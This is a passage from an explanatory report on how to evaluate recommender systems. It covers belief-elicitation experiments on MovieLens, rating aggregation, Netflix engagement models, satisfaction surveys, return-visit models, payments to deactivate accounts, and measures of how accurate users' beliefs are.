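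The researchers could not ask users what they expected of a film they had already watched, so the before-and-after comparison leaves out the films for which a recommendation was most persuasive. They call their test conservative for this reason. This may explain part of the gap, but repeated exposure could also have caused some of the effect. The experiment establishes that recommendations do more than a survey reminder does and that they change some beliefs, but it is less certain how much of the effect comes from those changes in belief.

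Recommendations also led users to look for information. Users visited the details page, which has a trailer, a synopsis and the cast, for 1.2% of the films that had only appeared in surveys, and the rate was 4.5 percentage points higher for recommended films. Appearing in a survey had no effect on visits. After visiting the page, users were less uncertain, and their expectations were about 0.19 stars closer to the prediction. This last comparison is not randomized, because users chose which pages to visit, but it suggests that a recommendation may inform people mainly by prompting them to find out more.

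A user's expectation can move toward the site's prediction without becoming more accurate. MovieLens doesn't sell films, and its users have good reason to trust it, but a commercial platform may have different incentives. In *Inflated Recommendations*, Peitz and Sobolev (2025) analyse policies under which some picky consumers are recommended a product that suits them badly. Suppose an honest prediction for the unsure user would be 3.6 stars, but the platform displays 4.2. If the user trusts the platform, they end up expecting 3.6 stars, whereas the honest prediction would have led them to expect 3.3. By the measure the MovieLens researchers used, the inflated recommendation would look more informative than the honest one.

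A better test compares the rating users expect to give a film with the one they give after watching it, and checks whether the errors are smaller for recommended films. On MovieLens, expected ratings matched later ones on average, and errors were larger when users had said they were unsure, so the answers are informative. However, the test covers only films that users went on to watch, and showing them a predicted rating can pull their later rating toward it, an effect called anchoring.

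### Collecting item beliefs

Asking users to complete a separate survey of ten films each day they return is demanding. The researchers invited 4,572 active MovieLens users to the experiment. Of these, 1,452 enrolled and 1,033 completed at least one survey, and 290 people opted out at some point. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2024) describes a less intrusive method that they tried for a longer data collection, from March 2023 to May 2024.

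The researchers used the second row of the homepage to ask users about eight films. Users could ignore the row, or mark a film as unseen and say how they expected to rate it and how certain they were. The films came from a monthly pool covering every genre. About half the pool consisted of the most popular films of all time and a quarter of highly rated ones, with the rest split between popular new releases, films that were gaining attention, and a few random picks. For each user, the system drew three films at random from this pool, four from the 100 it predicted the user would like best, and one recent release.

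Most users ignored the row. The site made 3,004,020 requests and received 28,457 answers, a response rate of just under 1%. While 19,182 users never answered, 3,199 answered at least once, and the typical one responded to about 3% of requests. The people who answer are unlikely to be a random sample. They may well be the ones who enjoy thinking about films, so their average beliefs could differ from those of all users.

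Choosing which films to ask about caused less trouble than choosing which people to ask. Users were no more likely to answer questions about popular films than obscure ones, or about films that divide opinion than films that don't. However, the researchers cut their pool from roughly 10,000 films to about 1,100 when they saw how few answers were arriving. A smaller pool covers less of the catalogue but gives a better picture of each film, because fewer films are left with only one or two answers.

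The dataset is least useful for measuring the effect of recommendations. On average, only 9.5% of the films a respondent gave beliefs about ever appeared in that person's recommendations, so the data contain few before-and-after pairs. There is also no control group, because the researchers had not randomized what the site recommended. The data can still help to predict what people expect of films. An evaluator who wants to measure the informational effect should ask about films that the system is about to recommend, and withhold some of those films at random, as in the 2021 experiment. Logging every request along with every answer, as the dataset does, also helps because it shows who did not answer.

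The formula uses a standard deviation, so the evaluator has to convert users' answers about certainty before using them. For an answer of 4 out of 5, the evaluator can estimate the standard deviation by taking all the films for which users answered 4 and later gave a rating, and measuring how far those ratings were from what the users had expected.

### When other people's ratings help

Many platforms also show users the average rating from earlier customers. The same formula applies, except that the average becomes more precise as ratings accumulate. If one person's rating has an SD of 2.0, the average of 16 ratings has an SD of 0.5. A user who expects 3.0 stars with an SD of 1.0 would move to 3.24 after a single rating of 4.2, but to 3.96 after 16 ratings averaging 4.2.

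An average rating becomes more precise as more people rate an item, but the extra precision is misleading if the raters have different tastes. If half the raters give a product 5 stars and the other half give it 2, everyone sees 3.5. More ratings make both kinds of customer more confident in a number that is wrong for each of them.

*Beyond the Stars* (Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,279 online workers in the United States chose between two paid quizzes about public figures and a dull counting task. The counting task left them with a guaranteed £2.50, while a quiz paid between £0.80 and £5.30, depending on how many questions they got right. Earnings measured how good each choice was for the worker, so the researchers did not have to infer welfare from behaviour.

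In one kind of market, participants had the same "tastes" in the sense that one quiz was easier for nearly everyone. In the other kind, the better quiz depended on age. A trial with other participants gave these average earnings:

| Participant | Quiz for the young | Quiz for the old |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | £3.89 | £2.46 |
| Over 50 | £2.38 | £4.00 |

Some participants chose without seeing ratings. Others entered one of 14 separate markets of each kind, one at a time, and saw the ratings that earlier participants in their market had left. By the second half of each sequence, enough ratings had accumulated to be useful. Where tastes were the same, participants in that half earned 14% more than people without ratings, and the share of quiz-takers who picked the better quiz rose from 32% to 73%.

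Where tastes differed, ratings had no significant effect on average earnings. The experiment was large enough that it would probably have detected a gain of £0.29, about two-thirds of the gain needed to match the other market. But young participants earned £0.77 more for every star by which the young people's quiz led in the ratings. Older participants earned an estimated £0.19 less, though that figure is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, so it deserves somewhat less weight than the main results.

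Two changes raised earnings where tastes differed. One displayed separate ratings from people under 30 and over 50. The other replaced ratings with a personal recommendation based on how well similar people had done. Average earnings were similar under both. The recommendation led more people to take a quiz, but those who took the right quiz earned less than people who took the right quiz after seeing ratings by age group. A likely reason is that the algorithm was trained only on people who had chosen to take each quiz, and they were probably better at it than those who had not. A film recommender trained only on people who chose to watch a film can have the same bias.

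Hiding a quiz's ratings until it had five didn't help. *Beyond the Stars* (Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reported that the delay made outcomes more similar across markets, but the 2026 version no longer finds this. The delay reduced the influence of the first few people's tastes, but a market's outcome then depended on which quiz reached five ratings first.

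The participants knew almost nothing else about the quizzes, and 97% of those who took one rated it. Real shoppers have other information, and far fewer of them leave ratings, so the 14% does not predict what would happen in a shop. The contrast between the two markets is more likely to carry over. Evaluators should therefore report a rating system's effects separately for groups whose tastes differ.

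### Estimating the value of recommendations from choices

Netflix has far more data than MovieLens, but its records contain choices and no stated beliefs. Zielnicki and colleagues therefore inferred the value of its recommendations from a model of choice. In simplified form, each title has this score for a user on a given day:

choice score = taste for the title + bonus if the system recommends it + chance

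The user watches the title with the highest score, or watches nothing if no title scores high enough. The model infers the user's taste from everything they have watched.

The effect of recommendation is hard to estimate because the system recommends what people already like. The researchers compared users whom the recommender represented similarly but who received different recommendations, and treated the remaining variation in recommendations as random. If the recommender used information about users that the model left out, the estimate would wrongly attribute some of the effect of users' taste to recommendation. To check the model, the researchers randomly showed some users more titles from a given category and others fewer, and recorded how viewing shifted between categories. The model's predicted shifts had a correlation of 0.86 with the measured shifts.

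They then used the model to simulate simpler recommenders. Replacing the current system with the method Netflix used ten years earlier, which finds patterns in who watched what, would reduce engagement by 4%. Recommending the most popular titles to everyone would reduce it by 12%. Recommending titles at random would reduce it by only 16%, partly because users could still search for titles and continue series they had already started.

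These figures measure value to Netflix. Zielnicki and colleagues expect better retention to reflect some benefit to users, but they don't estimate that benefit because the viewing data can be identical whether a recommendation helps or harms the user. Suppose a title has a taste score of 5, the user's next-best option scores 6, and a recommendation adds 2 to the title's score, so the user switches to it. If the recommendation correctly informed the user that they had underrated the title, its true value is 7 and they gain 1. If it only made the title more prominent, its true value is still 5 and they lose 1.

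A recommendation may lead users to correctly expect more of an item, or it may leave their expectations unchanged. Asking users what they expected of the item could help distinguish these cases.

### Why better recommendations can lower average match value

The second Netflix study, by Aridor and colleagues, is the 2025 test that withheld two months of recommender improvements from a control group. Because it randomized the recommender itself, it didn't need a model to estimate the effects. Besides viewing hours, the researchers measured match value in two rough ways. One was whether people watched at least 15, 30 or 45 minutes of a title on the first day, or all of it if it was shorter. The other was whether they gave it a thumbs-up when Netflix asked.

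With the improved system, users found about 1.3% more titles that they watched past each of the 15-, 30- and 45-minute marks, and gave 0.57% more thumbs-ups. But the share of plays that reached 30 minutes fell slightly, as did the share of titles that received a thumbs-up. The shares of plays that reached 15 and 45 minutes didn't change.

Both results can follow from a real improvement. A user might watch three titles in a week with match values of 8, 8 and 5, an average of 7. A better recommender replaces the weakest title with one worth 7 and adds one worth 4 on an evening when the user would otherwise have watched nothing. The total rises from 21 to 27, but the average falls to 6.75. The average can move in either direction because the improved choice raises it while the additional, weaker choice lowers it.

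The Netflix data fit this account, because the more titles people played, the lower the match value of each additional title. The researchers then tried to account for the extra plays by assuming first that they were the new group's best plays and then that they were its worst. The resulting range was too wide to show whether the replacement titles were better or worse than the ones they replaced.

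An evaluator who tracked only the average would penalize a system for helping people on evenings when little appealed to them, while one who tracked only the total would reward it for any additional viewing. In the example, the fourth title benefits the user only if it is better than what they would have done otherwise, which Netflix doesn't observe. The most informative addition would be to ask a random sample of users what they would have done instead.

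### Wider choices for each user, more similar choices across users

Information about one item also changes what people believe about others. *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar, 2019) simulates users who learn in this way. These users narrow their range of content even without a recommender, whereas "filter bubble" usually means that personalization confines people to a narrow range.

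Suppose a user expects 3.0 stars from every film, with an SD of 1.0, and the correlation between the values of a film and its sequel is 0.5. The user watches the first film and finds it worth 4.5. Their expectation for the sequel rises by half the surprise, to 3.75, while their expectation for an unrelated film stays at 3.0. The sequel is the natural next choice, and if it is good too, the user has more reason to keep choosing similar films.

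Caution makes the narrowing stronger. The simulated users may dislike uncertainty, and they value an item at

expected value − ½ × γ × SD²

where γ measures how much they dislike it. Suppose γ is 0.4 and the first film turned out to be worth exactly 3.0. The user's expectation for the sequel doesn't change, but SD² falls from 1.0 to 0.75, because they now know more about films of that kind. The sequel is worth 2.85 to them and the unrelated film 2.80, so they choose the sequel even though the first film was nothing special.

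Recommendations counteract this by giving users information about distant items. In the model, an item's value is the sum of a personal part and a part common to everyone, and the recommender has information only about the common part. For example, a fan of thrillers and a fan of westerns, neither of whom would otherwise have looked at musicals, both learn that a certain musical is excellent and try it. Each now watches a wider range of films, but their choices overlap more than before.

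The MovieLens experiment supports part of this account. Users were less uncertain about films that resembled ones they had already watched, but the researchers found no sign that recommending a film changed users' beliefs about similar films.

The growing similarity between users depends on the assumption that the recommender can predict only the tastes people share. Netflix's system also predicts individual taste, and improving it had the opposite effect. The chance that two plays picked at random are of the same title, a standard measure of concentration, fell by 1.2% as viewing moved from the biggest hits to moderately popular titles. The comparison was with a slightly older recommender, so it doesn't show whether people watch more similar things than they would with no recommender.

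Diversity is also a poor measure of welfare. In the simulations, users who consumed a more diverse set of items were not always better off. Someone who knows they love westerns may gain little from watching five other genres, and whether they gain anything depends on how good those films are for them compared with the westerns they gave up.

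## Measuring satisfaction with surveys, return visits and money valuations

To find out whether users were glad they watched something, an evaluator can ask them about items they have just seen, study when they come back, or measure how much money they would want to stay off the service. Viewing hours and the variety of what they watch don't show this.

### Choosing the question

An item-level survey is a short question about one item the user has just seen. Jonathan Stray, who helped write the 2024 industry review of non-engagement signals, explained in an interview (Hendrix, 2024, *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*) that a click doesn't show what a person thought of an article after reading it, and that one way to find out is to ask. YouTube has asked viewers whether a video was informative, inspiring, funny or misleading, and Facebook has asked whether a post was good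 for the world.

A survey's wording largely determines which welfare standard it can be used for. *Retentive Relevance*, a 2026 Meta study by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, compared three questions about recommended videos, using answers collected in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025.

| Name | What users were asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Interest Matching | "To what extent does this video match your interests?" | 58,872 |
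| Worth Your Time | "Was this video worth your time?" | 76,263 |
| Retentive Relevance | How likely or unlikely they were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this" | 63,708 |

People's answers to these questions are related but not interchangeable. Users' average answers to the return question correlated at 0.63 with their answers on whether videos were worth their time, and at 0.58 with their answers on interest. For videos about learning, motivation and DIY, answers to the return question correlated more strongly with worth than with interest (0.69 against 0.55). For videos about celebrities, technology and fashion, they correlated more strongly with interest (0.65 against 0.51).

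None of the three questions would have revealed Ruth's false belief about microwaves, because the videos matched her interests, she thought they were worth her time, and she meant to come back for more. The question about returning is also the closest to the company's own goal. People can expect to return to something they wish they could give up, so a high score is weak evidence that they would approve of the recommendations on reflection.

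A team should also check that people understand the question as intended. Bakhshi and colleagues had eight people think aloud about their question for half an hour each, and seven could consistently tell it apart from the other two questions. All eight lived in the United States, so the interviews couldn't reveal problems with the translated versions.

### Deciding whom to ask, and allowing for who answers

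In a 2026 post about Reels, Facebook's short videos, Meta describes a survey that runs every day. Meta picks some viewing sessions at random and asks users, after a video, to rate from 1 to 5 how well it matched their interests.

The videos that a survey asks about have to be chosen at random from a set that includes ones people disliked. In Bakhshi and colleagues' survey, the question could follow any recommended video, whether the user had watched, liked or skipped it. If the question had appeared only after complete viewings, it would mostly have reached people who were enjoying themselves.

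Even with random sampling, some kinds of people answer more often than others. Suppose the question appears after 10,000 viewings by frequent users and 10,000 by occasional users. Frequent users answer 4% of the time, and 60% of their answers are favourable. Occasional users answer 1% of the time, and 30% of theirs are favourable. The raw result is:

favourable share = (240 + 30) / (400 + 100) = 54%

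To correct this, the evaluator divides 1 by each group's chance of answering and uses the result as a weight. An answer from a frequent user then counts 25 times, and one from an occasional user counts 100 times:

favourable share = (240 × 25 + 30 × 100) / (400 × 25 + 100 × 100) = 45%

That is the average of 60% and 30%, which is correct when each group accounts for half the viewings. Bakhshi and colleagues estimated each person's chance of answering from their age, region, time on the platform, and viewing and engagement habits. After weighting, the people who answered differed from everyone else by less than 0.1 standard deviations on each of these traits.

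Weights can't correct for a difference that the platform hasn't recorded. Suppose half the viewers of a video like it, and these viewers answer the survey 2% of the time while the rest answer 1% of the time. Two-thirds of the answers will be favourable, even if all the viewers have the same age, region and habits. Google's *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* concerns this kind of bias in a large commercial recommender that ranks partly by predicted satisfaction. In such a system, a bias in a few people's answers can affect what everybody sees. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) overstates the accuracy of questionnaire answers by treating them as a direct reflection of users' true satisfaction.

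### Predicting the answers that nobody gave

Meta collects thousands of survey answers a day, but people watch far more videos than that, so it trains a model to predict how any user would answer about any video. The model's inputs are the main ranking model's predictions of what users will do, along with some new information about users and videos. Using these existing predictions allows it to learn from relatively few answers. Meta reduces the five-point scale to two categories for training, and the model outputs the probability that a user is satisfied with a video.

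Meta compared the model with the rule of thumb it had previously used to guess users' interests. Precision is the share of videos flagged as matches that users confirmed. Recall is the share of real matches that the method flagged, and accuracy is the share of all videos it classified correctly.

| | Old rule | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall | 45.4% | 66.1% |
| Accuracy | 59.5% | 71.5% |

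Social Media Today reported that alignment with users' interests had risen from 48.3% to more than 70%, but it appears to have compared the old precision with the new accuracy. Precision rose to 63.2%.

Meta's figures imply that about 393 of every 1,000 videos were real matches. The old rule would flag about 369 of the 1,000 and be right about 178 of them, while the survey model would flag about 411 and be right about 260. The old rule was easy to beat, since a rule that never flagged anything would have been 61% accurate. The survey model is clearly better, but more than a third of the videos it flags are still not matches.

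### Using the predictions to rank

Meta adds the predicted answer to its final ranking formula, where it modestly raises videos that are likely to match a user's interests and lowers those that are not. Meta also uses the predictions earlier, when gathering candidate videos. In a test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Violations of the platform's content rules fell by 0.34%. Meta reports that retention also improved, but gives no figure.

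The change in ratings is the least surprising of these results, because Meta trained the model to predict answers to the same question. A stricter evaluation would judge the outcome with a different question that was not used in training, such as whether the video was worth the user's time.

Bakhshi and colleagues give the formula for a similar adjustment. Their model estimates p, the probability that a user would say they were likely to return for similar posts. They trained it on the clearly positive and clearly negative answers, because including the neutral ones made it worse at telling the two apart. The ranking then uses p as follows:

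final score = base score + boost − demotion

boost = α if p is above 0.76, and otherwise 0

demotion = β × (0.38 − p) if p is below 0.38, and otherwise 0

They set the upper threshold so that 80% of the model's positive predictions would be right, and the lower one so that 60% of its negative predictions would be. The platform can tune α and β. In the earlier example, post A scored 0.15 and post B scored 0.24. If α is 0.10, β is 0.5, and p is 0.80 for A and 0.30 for B, A rises to 0.25 and B falls to 0.20, so A ranks first. If p were 0.75 for A, A would get no boost and stay behind B.

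The argument for using this question is that the answers help predict behaviour. A model given a user's past four weeks of activity, what they had done that day and what they had just watched predicted whether they would return the next day with 78.0% accuracy. When the model was also given the user's answer to the return question, accuracy rose to 83.0%. For users with little history, accuracy rose from 73.0% to 76.0%, and the chance that the model would rank a random returning user above a random non-returning one rose from 63% to 70%. Neither of the other two questions made a significant difference.

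That is a lot of information from one answer about one video, but it doesn't show that the video made the person return. People who open the app every morning may say they are likely to come back no matter what they just watched.

Bakhshi and colleagues ran a 14-day experiment to test whether ranking by the predicted answers brings people back. Sessions per user rose by 0.030% (95% confidence interval 0.004% to 0.056%), reported content fell by 1.36%, and use of the "not interested" button fell by 2.6%. The paper also calls these changes percentage points, but a count of sessions can only change in percent. Users apparently saw less that they objected to, but the effect on how often they came back was tiny. The preprint, *Retentive Relevance* (2025), called the improvements substantial. The published version drops that word and says the study doesn't establish longer-run value to users.

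The survey answers share little information with any single engagement signal, which Bakhshi and colleagues take as evidence that the survey adds new information. But their model predicts those answers largely from engagement. If part of a person's satisfaction isn't reflected in their behaviour or in the description of the video, the model can't learn to predict it, however many answers the platform collects.

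### What other platforms have found

Many platforms now rank partly by predicted survey answers, and the experts who contributed to the industry review agreed that this can improve retention. *USM* (2024) describes surveys in TikTok's feed that aim to limit bad experiences. Dislikes and complaints are scarce compared with signs of approval, so a system that learns from ordinary feedback can neglect them.

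Platforms also have easier ways to collect complaints. Stray told Hendrix that most feed controls are used by only 1% or 2% of users, but that many more use the small X that removes a post from view on Facebook and Instagram. Use of the X correlates strongly with survey answers, so it can partly replace surveys.

The most informative test of non-engagement signals may be one that Facebook began in 2019. For some users, it removed quality terms from the feed, such as predictions of whether a post was clickbait or a source was authoritative, and those users eventually used the platform less. Ravi Iyer, a former Meta employee who also worked on the review, said the benefit of keeping the terms took two years to appear. An experiment as short as Bakhshi and colleagues' would have missed it. However, the test covered quality terms in general, so it doesn't show how much predicted survey answers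 contribute.

### Ranking by what users say they want

The platforms use survey predictions only to adjust a ranking that still depends mainly on engagement. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues examined what might happen if the ranking were based on users' stated preferences instead.

In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users through an online work platform. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers retrieved the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order. They reported the emotions in each tweet, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also said whether the author was hostile to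 the opposing side and how the tweet had changed their view of each side.

The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than the newest tweets, by 0.47 SD, and more hostility toward political opponents, by 0.24 SD. Readers felt angrier, by 0.27 SD, and viewed their own political opponents more negatively, by 0.17 SD. They also felt happier, by 0.12 SD, so the algorithm seems to have favoured strong emotion in general. Among political tweets, however, anger dominated, and those the algorithm chose expressed 0.75 SD more of it than the newest ones.

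Users wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the newest ones (by 0.06 SD), but wanted its political tweets less (by 0.18 SD). In Twitter's own experiments, people had spent more time on the site with the algorithm, so time spent would have wrongly suggested that users preferred its political tweets.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the roughly twenty tweets that person had rated. They scored each tweet 1 if the person wanted to see others like it, 0 if the person was indifferent and −1 if the person did not, and kept the ten with the highest scores. The tweets in this feed expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety than those in the algorithm's feed, were less partisan, and expressed more happiness.

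But the improvement came almost entirely from showing readers fewer tweets from political opponents and less hostility toward their own side. Hostility toward the opponents stayed about the same, so a Democrat, for example, would have seen fewer attacks on Democrats but about as many on Republicans. Readers' views of the two sides did not differ significantly from those under the algorithm. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets, instead of at random, made the feed much less hostile without showing people more from their own side.

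A real platform could choose from thousands of tweets, perhaps including civil ones from opponents that users would welcome. It would also have to predict people's answers, whereas this feed used answers participants had already given. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey, and they rated every tweet instead of scrolling past some. The study is good evidence that engagement and stated preference diverge, but only a rough guide to a full ranking by stated preference.

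A similar gap appears when researchers ask people about their values in general. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues studied 715 American users of X in autumn 2024 (*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, 2026). They used a language model to label the values expressed in posts, such as tradition or caring for others. Users' own values had an average correlation of 0.30 with those in posts from the accounts they followed, and −0.15 with the values the algorithm amplified.

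Replies may help explain this. People tended to like and repost posts that fitted their values, but the posts they replied to fitted much less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. X's published code gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so users who argue with posts may be training the algorithm to show them more posts like those. The evidence for this explanation is limited to 961 recorded actions by 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues call for an experiment to test it. An evaluator who can't survey every user could use a small survey to check which kinds of engagement match what people say they value.

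### Inferring value from return visits

Most people ignore surveys, but platforms can record every visit. In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) propose to infer how much users value a platform from the timing of their visits. They follow Kleinberg and colleagues in distinguishing a user's impulsive self from the reflective one. They assume that a session that appealed only to the impulsive self may bring someone back within hours, while a session the person valued continues to bring them back over a longer period.

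They use a Hawkes process, a model in which each event temporarily makes further events more likely. Researchers also use such models for earthquakes and their aftershocks. At any moment, a user's expected rate of visits is:

rate = μ + the sum, over past sessions, of [a₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + a₂β₂e^(−β₂s)]

Here μ is the rate at which the user would visit anyway, and s is the time since a past session. That session directly triggers, on average, a₁ extra visits through impulse and a₂ through value, and both numbers depend on what the user saw. The two effects fade at rates β₁ and β₂, and the method assumes that the impulse effect fades faster (β₁ > β₂).

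Suppose that time is in days and that β₁ is 4 and β₂ is 1. One session is mostly moreish, with a₁ = 0.4 and a₂ = 0.1, and another is mostly valuable, with those numbers reversed. Their contributions to the rate of visits are:

| Time since the session | Moreish session | Valuable session |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately after | 1.70 a day | 0.80 a day |
| 1 day | 0.07 a day | 0.15 a day |
| 2 days | 0.01 a day | 0.05 a day |

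Each session directly triggers half an extra visit on average, so a monthly count of visits would not distinguish them. Their timing does.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, their method can recover the separate effects of value and impulse given enough data. In simulations, ranking by estimated value gave users the highest utility available. Ranking by value and impulse combined, a proxy for engagement, gave them about half as much when the two conflicted even mildly. When the two effects faded at the same speed, the method could not separate them.

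One of the simulations used about a million sessions from a single simulated user. Someone who opened an app ten times a day would take 280 years to produce that many, so a platform would have to pool data from users with similar tastes, as Agarwal and colleagues suggest. Their proof also assumes that a session's content doesn't depend on the timing of the user's earlier visits, but real feeds adapt after each visit.

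The most important assumption in Agarwal and colleagues' method is that the effect of impulse fades faster than the effect of value. Their model can separate a fast effect from a slow one, but it can't establish that the slow one is good for the user. A habit can last for years, and the model leaves out long-term addiction. A video that teaches someone to mend a tap may also be valuable because they don't need to return. Agarwal and colleagues cite evidence that value and long-term retention generally go together, but they tested their method only on synthetic data.

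### Paying people to leave

Economists estimate what a platform is worth to its users by offering them money to give it up. In a common procedure, a participant states the lowest payment they would accept to deactivate their account for a set period, such as four weeks. The researchers then draw a price at random. If the price is at least as high as the stated amount, the participant receives that price and deactivates the account. Otherwise they keep the account and receive nothing. Participants do best to state their true minimum, because a higher figure could lose them an offer they would have liked, and a lower one could commit them to an offer they wouldn't.

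The best-known study of this kind is *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), by Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues. Before the 2018 midterm elections, they asked 2,743 American Facebook users how much they would need to be paid to leave the site for four weeks. The median was about $100. From those willing to leave for $102, they randomly selected who would be paid to do so. Those who left reported slightly higher well-being, by about 0.09 SD, but knew less about the news. Larger experiments in the weeks before the 2020 election had similar results. In a 2025 analysis, Allcott and colleagues found that people who left Facebook for six weeks improved by 0.06 SD on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, compared with people who left for one week.

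People thus demanded substantial sums to give up something that, on average, seems to have made them slightly less happy. One explanation is a lack of self-control, and *Digital Addiction* (2022), by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, estimated that self-control problems account for about 31% of social media use. But people also value things other than well-being, and someone may reasonably pay to stay informed or keep in touch with friends.

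The price people put on a platform can also reflect how much they would dislike being the only one to leave. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues found that American college students wanted to be paid an average of $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks while others stayed, but would have paid an average of $28 for everyone, including themselves, to leave. The usual measure would value TikTok at $59 per student, even though many would have preferred that nobody used it.

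These prices cover everything a platform offers, including messages, groups and photographs of friends. To value a recommender, an evaluator could randomly assign users to two versions, wait several weeks and ask both groups for their price. The difference would estimate how much more the better version is worth, but it would probably be small and hard to detect. If prices had a standard deviation of $150, each group would need about 14,000 people for an 80% chance of detecting a $5 difference. Researchers can also alter feeds without the platform's help. ProMarket's *how toxic content drives user engagement on social media* (2025) describes a study that used a browser extension to estimate how toxic content affects engagement and welfare.

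### When the system has shaped the answer

Surveys, return visits and prices all measure what a person values at the time of measurement, so all three would have favoured clips once Recommender A had changed its user's tastes. A platform that trains on recent answers may then reinforce the change, because it would treat the new taste as evidence for showing more clips.

Even when tastes are stable, item-level surveys can also miss regret about a session as a whole. Someone may honestly rate the fortieth video of the night as a good match for their interests and still regret staying up for it. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their question covers only a single recommendation, not the whole session.

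An evaluator can detect some changes in users' standards by having both groups in an experiment rate the same items. Suppose recommenders A and B both score 8 when each group rates only its own feed. If both groups instead rate the same five clips and five documentaries, A's users might give the clips 8 and the documentaries 3, while B's users do the opposite. This method requires showing people some items their recommender would not have chosen. The ratings also don't show whether users learned something about the items or came to value different things.

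Time away from a platform can change valuations too. After four weeks without Facebook, the people in the 2018 experiment used it about a fifth less than the control group and asked for less money to leave again. They may have learned they could manage without it, or they may have lost a habit that had raised their asking price. Either way, the price people name while using a platform every day may overstate what it is worth to them.

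## Measuring the accuracy of users' beliefs about the world

Satisfaction surveys miss errors like Ruth's belief that microwaves make food radioactive. To catch them, an evaluator has to compare what users believe with the facts. Beliefs about the world are easier to judge than tastes in one respect, because a feed can't change the facts they are judged against. The hard part is deciding which facts to ask about, and much of the data that is easiest to collect describes the feed rather than its readers.

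### From the feed to the reader

The least direct measure is the reliability of the sources people see. Researchers match the links in posts against lists of reliable and unreliable outlets, and count how often people see each kind. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, did this for 40.3 million posts about the 2024 American election. They could label only 2.2% of the posts, because only about one in ten contained a link and the lists covered few of the linked sites. A source rating can also be wrong about a particular story, since unreliable outlets publish many true ones. Source ratings are fast, though, because a platform can look up an outlet as soon as someone posts a link, before anyone has checked the claim.

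Measuring the share of false items in the feed is more direct, but someone has to check each item. Researchers can instead ask people which rumours they have heard, although memory is a poor record of exposure. In *Following news on social media boosts knowledge, belief accuracy and trust*, Altay, Hoes and Wojcieszak (2025) asked participants about an invented story on a Brazilian system for detecting illegal logging, and 14.2% said they had come across it. The researchers used these answers to correct for people's tendency to claim familiarity with stories they hadn't seen.

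Neither measure shows what people came to believe from the feed, because a reader may scroll past a false post or read it without believing it. News quizzes test readers' knowledge directly. Altay and colleagues asked for the date of the next European election, the name of a government minister and the southernmost town in the Gaza Strip. These questions show whether someone has learned facts, but a person could answer all of them correctly and still share Ruth's belief about microwaves.

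A quiz measures what people know better than asking them how informed they feel. *I Feel Informed?* followed South Korean internet users from 2022 to 2023, with 2,058 people in the first survey and 1,264 in the second. Those who more often came across news by accident on social media felt better informed, but their quiz scores were no better.

The most direct way to measure the accuracy of people's beliefs is to ask them to rate specific claims, some true and some false. This can detect both false beliefs they have acquired and facts they have missed.

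### Discernment and the mix of claims

Researchers often summarize these ratings as discernment, which is belief in true claims minus belief in false ones. Suppose that group A used one recommender and group B another, and that afterwards they give these answers:

| | Believes true claims | Believes false claims | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80% | 40% | 40 points |
| Group B | 60% | 10% | 50 points |

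B has the better discernment. But discernment gives true and false claims equal weight, as if people met equal numbers of each. If 95% of the claims people meet are true, the share each group judges correctly is:

A: 0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 60% = 79%

B: 0.95 × 60% + 0.05 × 90% = 61.5%

Group A is now well ahead because group B rejects so many true claims. The two groups tie when 60% of claims are true, and A does better when the share is higher.

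The share of correct judgements would be a poor replacement for discernment, because someone who believed every claim would be right 95% of the time and beat both groups without being able to tell true from false. Some mistakes are also worse than others. Out of 100 claims, A misses 19 true ones and believes 2 false ones, while B misses 38 true ones and believes 0.5 false ones on average. B's caution is better only if believing a false claim is at least about 13 times as bad as missing a true one. That is plausible for a dangerous medical claim but not for most news about a cabinet reshuffle.

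An evaluator should report belief in true claims and belief in false claims separately, so that readers can apply their own estimates of how common falsehoods are and how much harm they do. A test needs enough false claims to measure belief in them precisely, even if they are rare in the feed. The evaluator can then weight the results for true and false claims to match their real proportions there.

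The choice of claims also matters. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* used six headlines about real events from the past week and six plausible ones that the researchers had made up. Nobody could have seen the made-up headlines in a feed, so they test whether people can spot a fake, but not whether the feed has given them a false belief. Testing that requires false claims that were circulating.

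In *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, Li, Bond and colleagues (2026) surveyed one panel of Americans during the 2020 election and another during the COVID-19 pandemic. Before each survey, they found the news stories that had drawn the most engagement on social media, selected those whose central claim they could classify as true or false, and turned each claim into a short statement. They scored people on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means sorting every claim correctly. The average score was about 0.75.

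Tracking software recorded how much time 624 people in the election panel and 1,010 in the pandemic panel spent on Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and Instagram. Li and colleagues found no significant link between recorded use of any of these platforms and the accuracy of participants' beliefs. However, two people can spend an hour a day on YouTube and see entirely different videos, so this result can't show whether one ranking informs people better than another.

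### Asking for probabilities

A true-or-false answer hides how sure people are. An evaluator can instead ask how likely a claim is to be true and score the answer with the Brier score, a common scoring rule:

penalty = (stated probability − outcome)²

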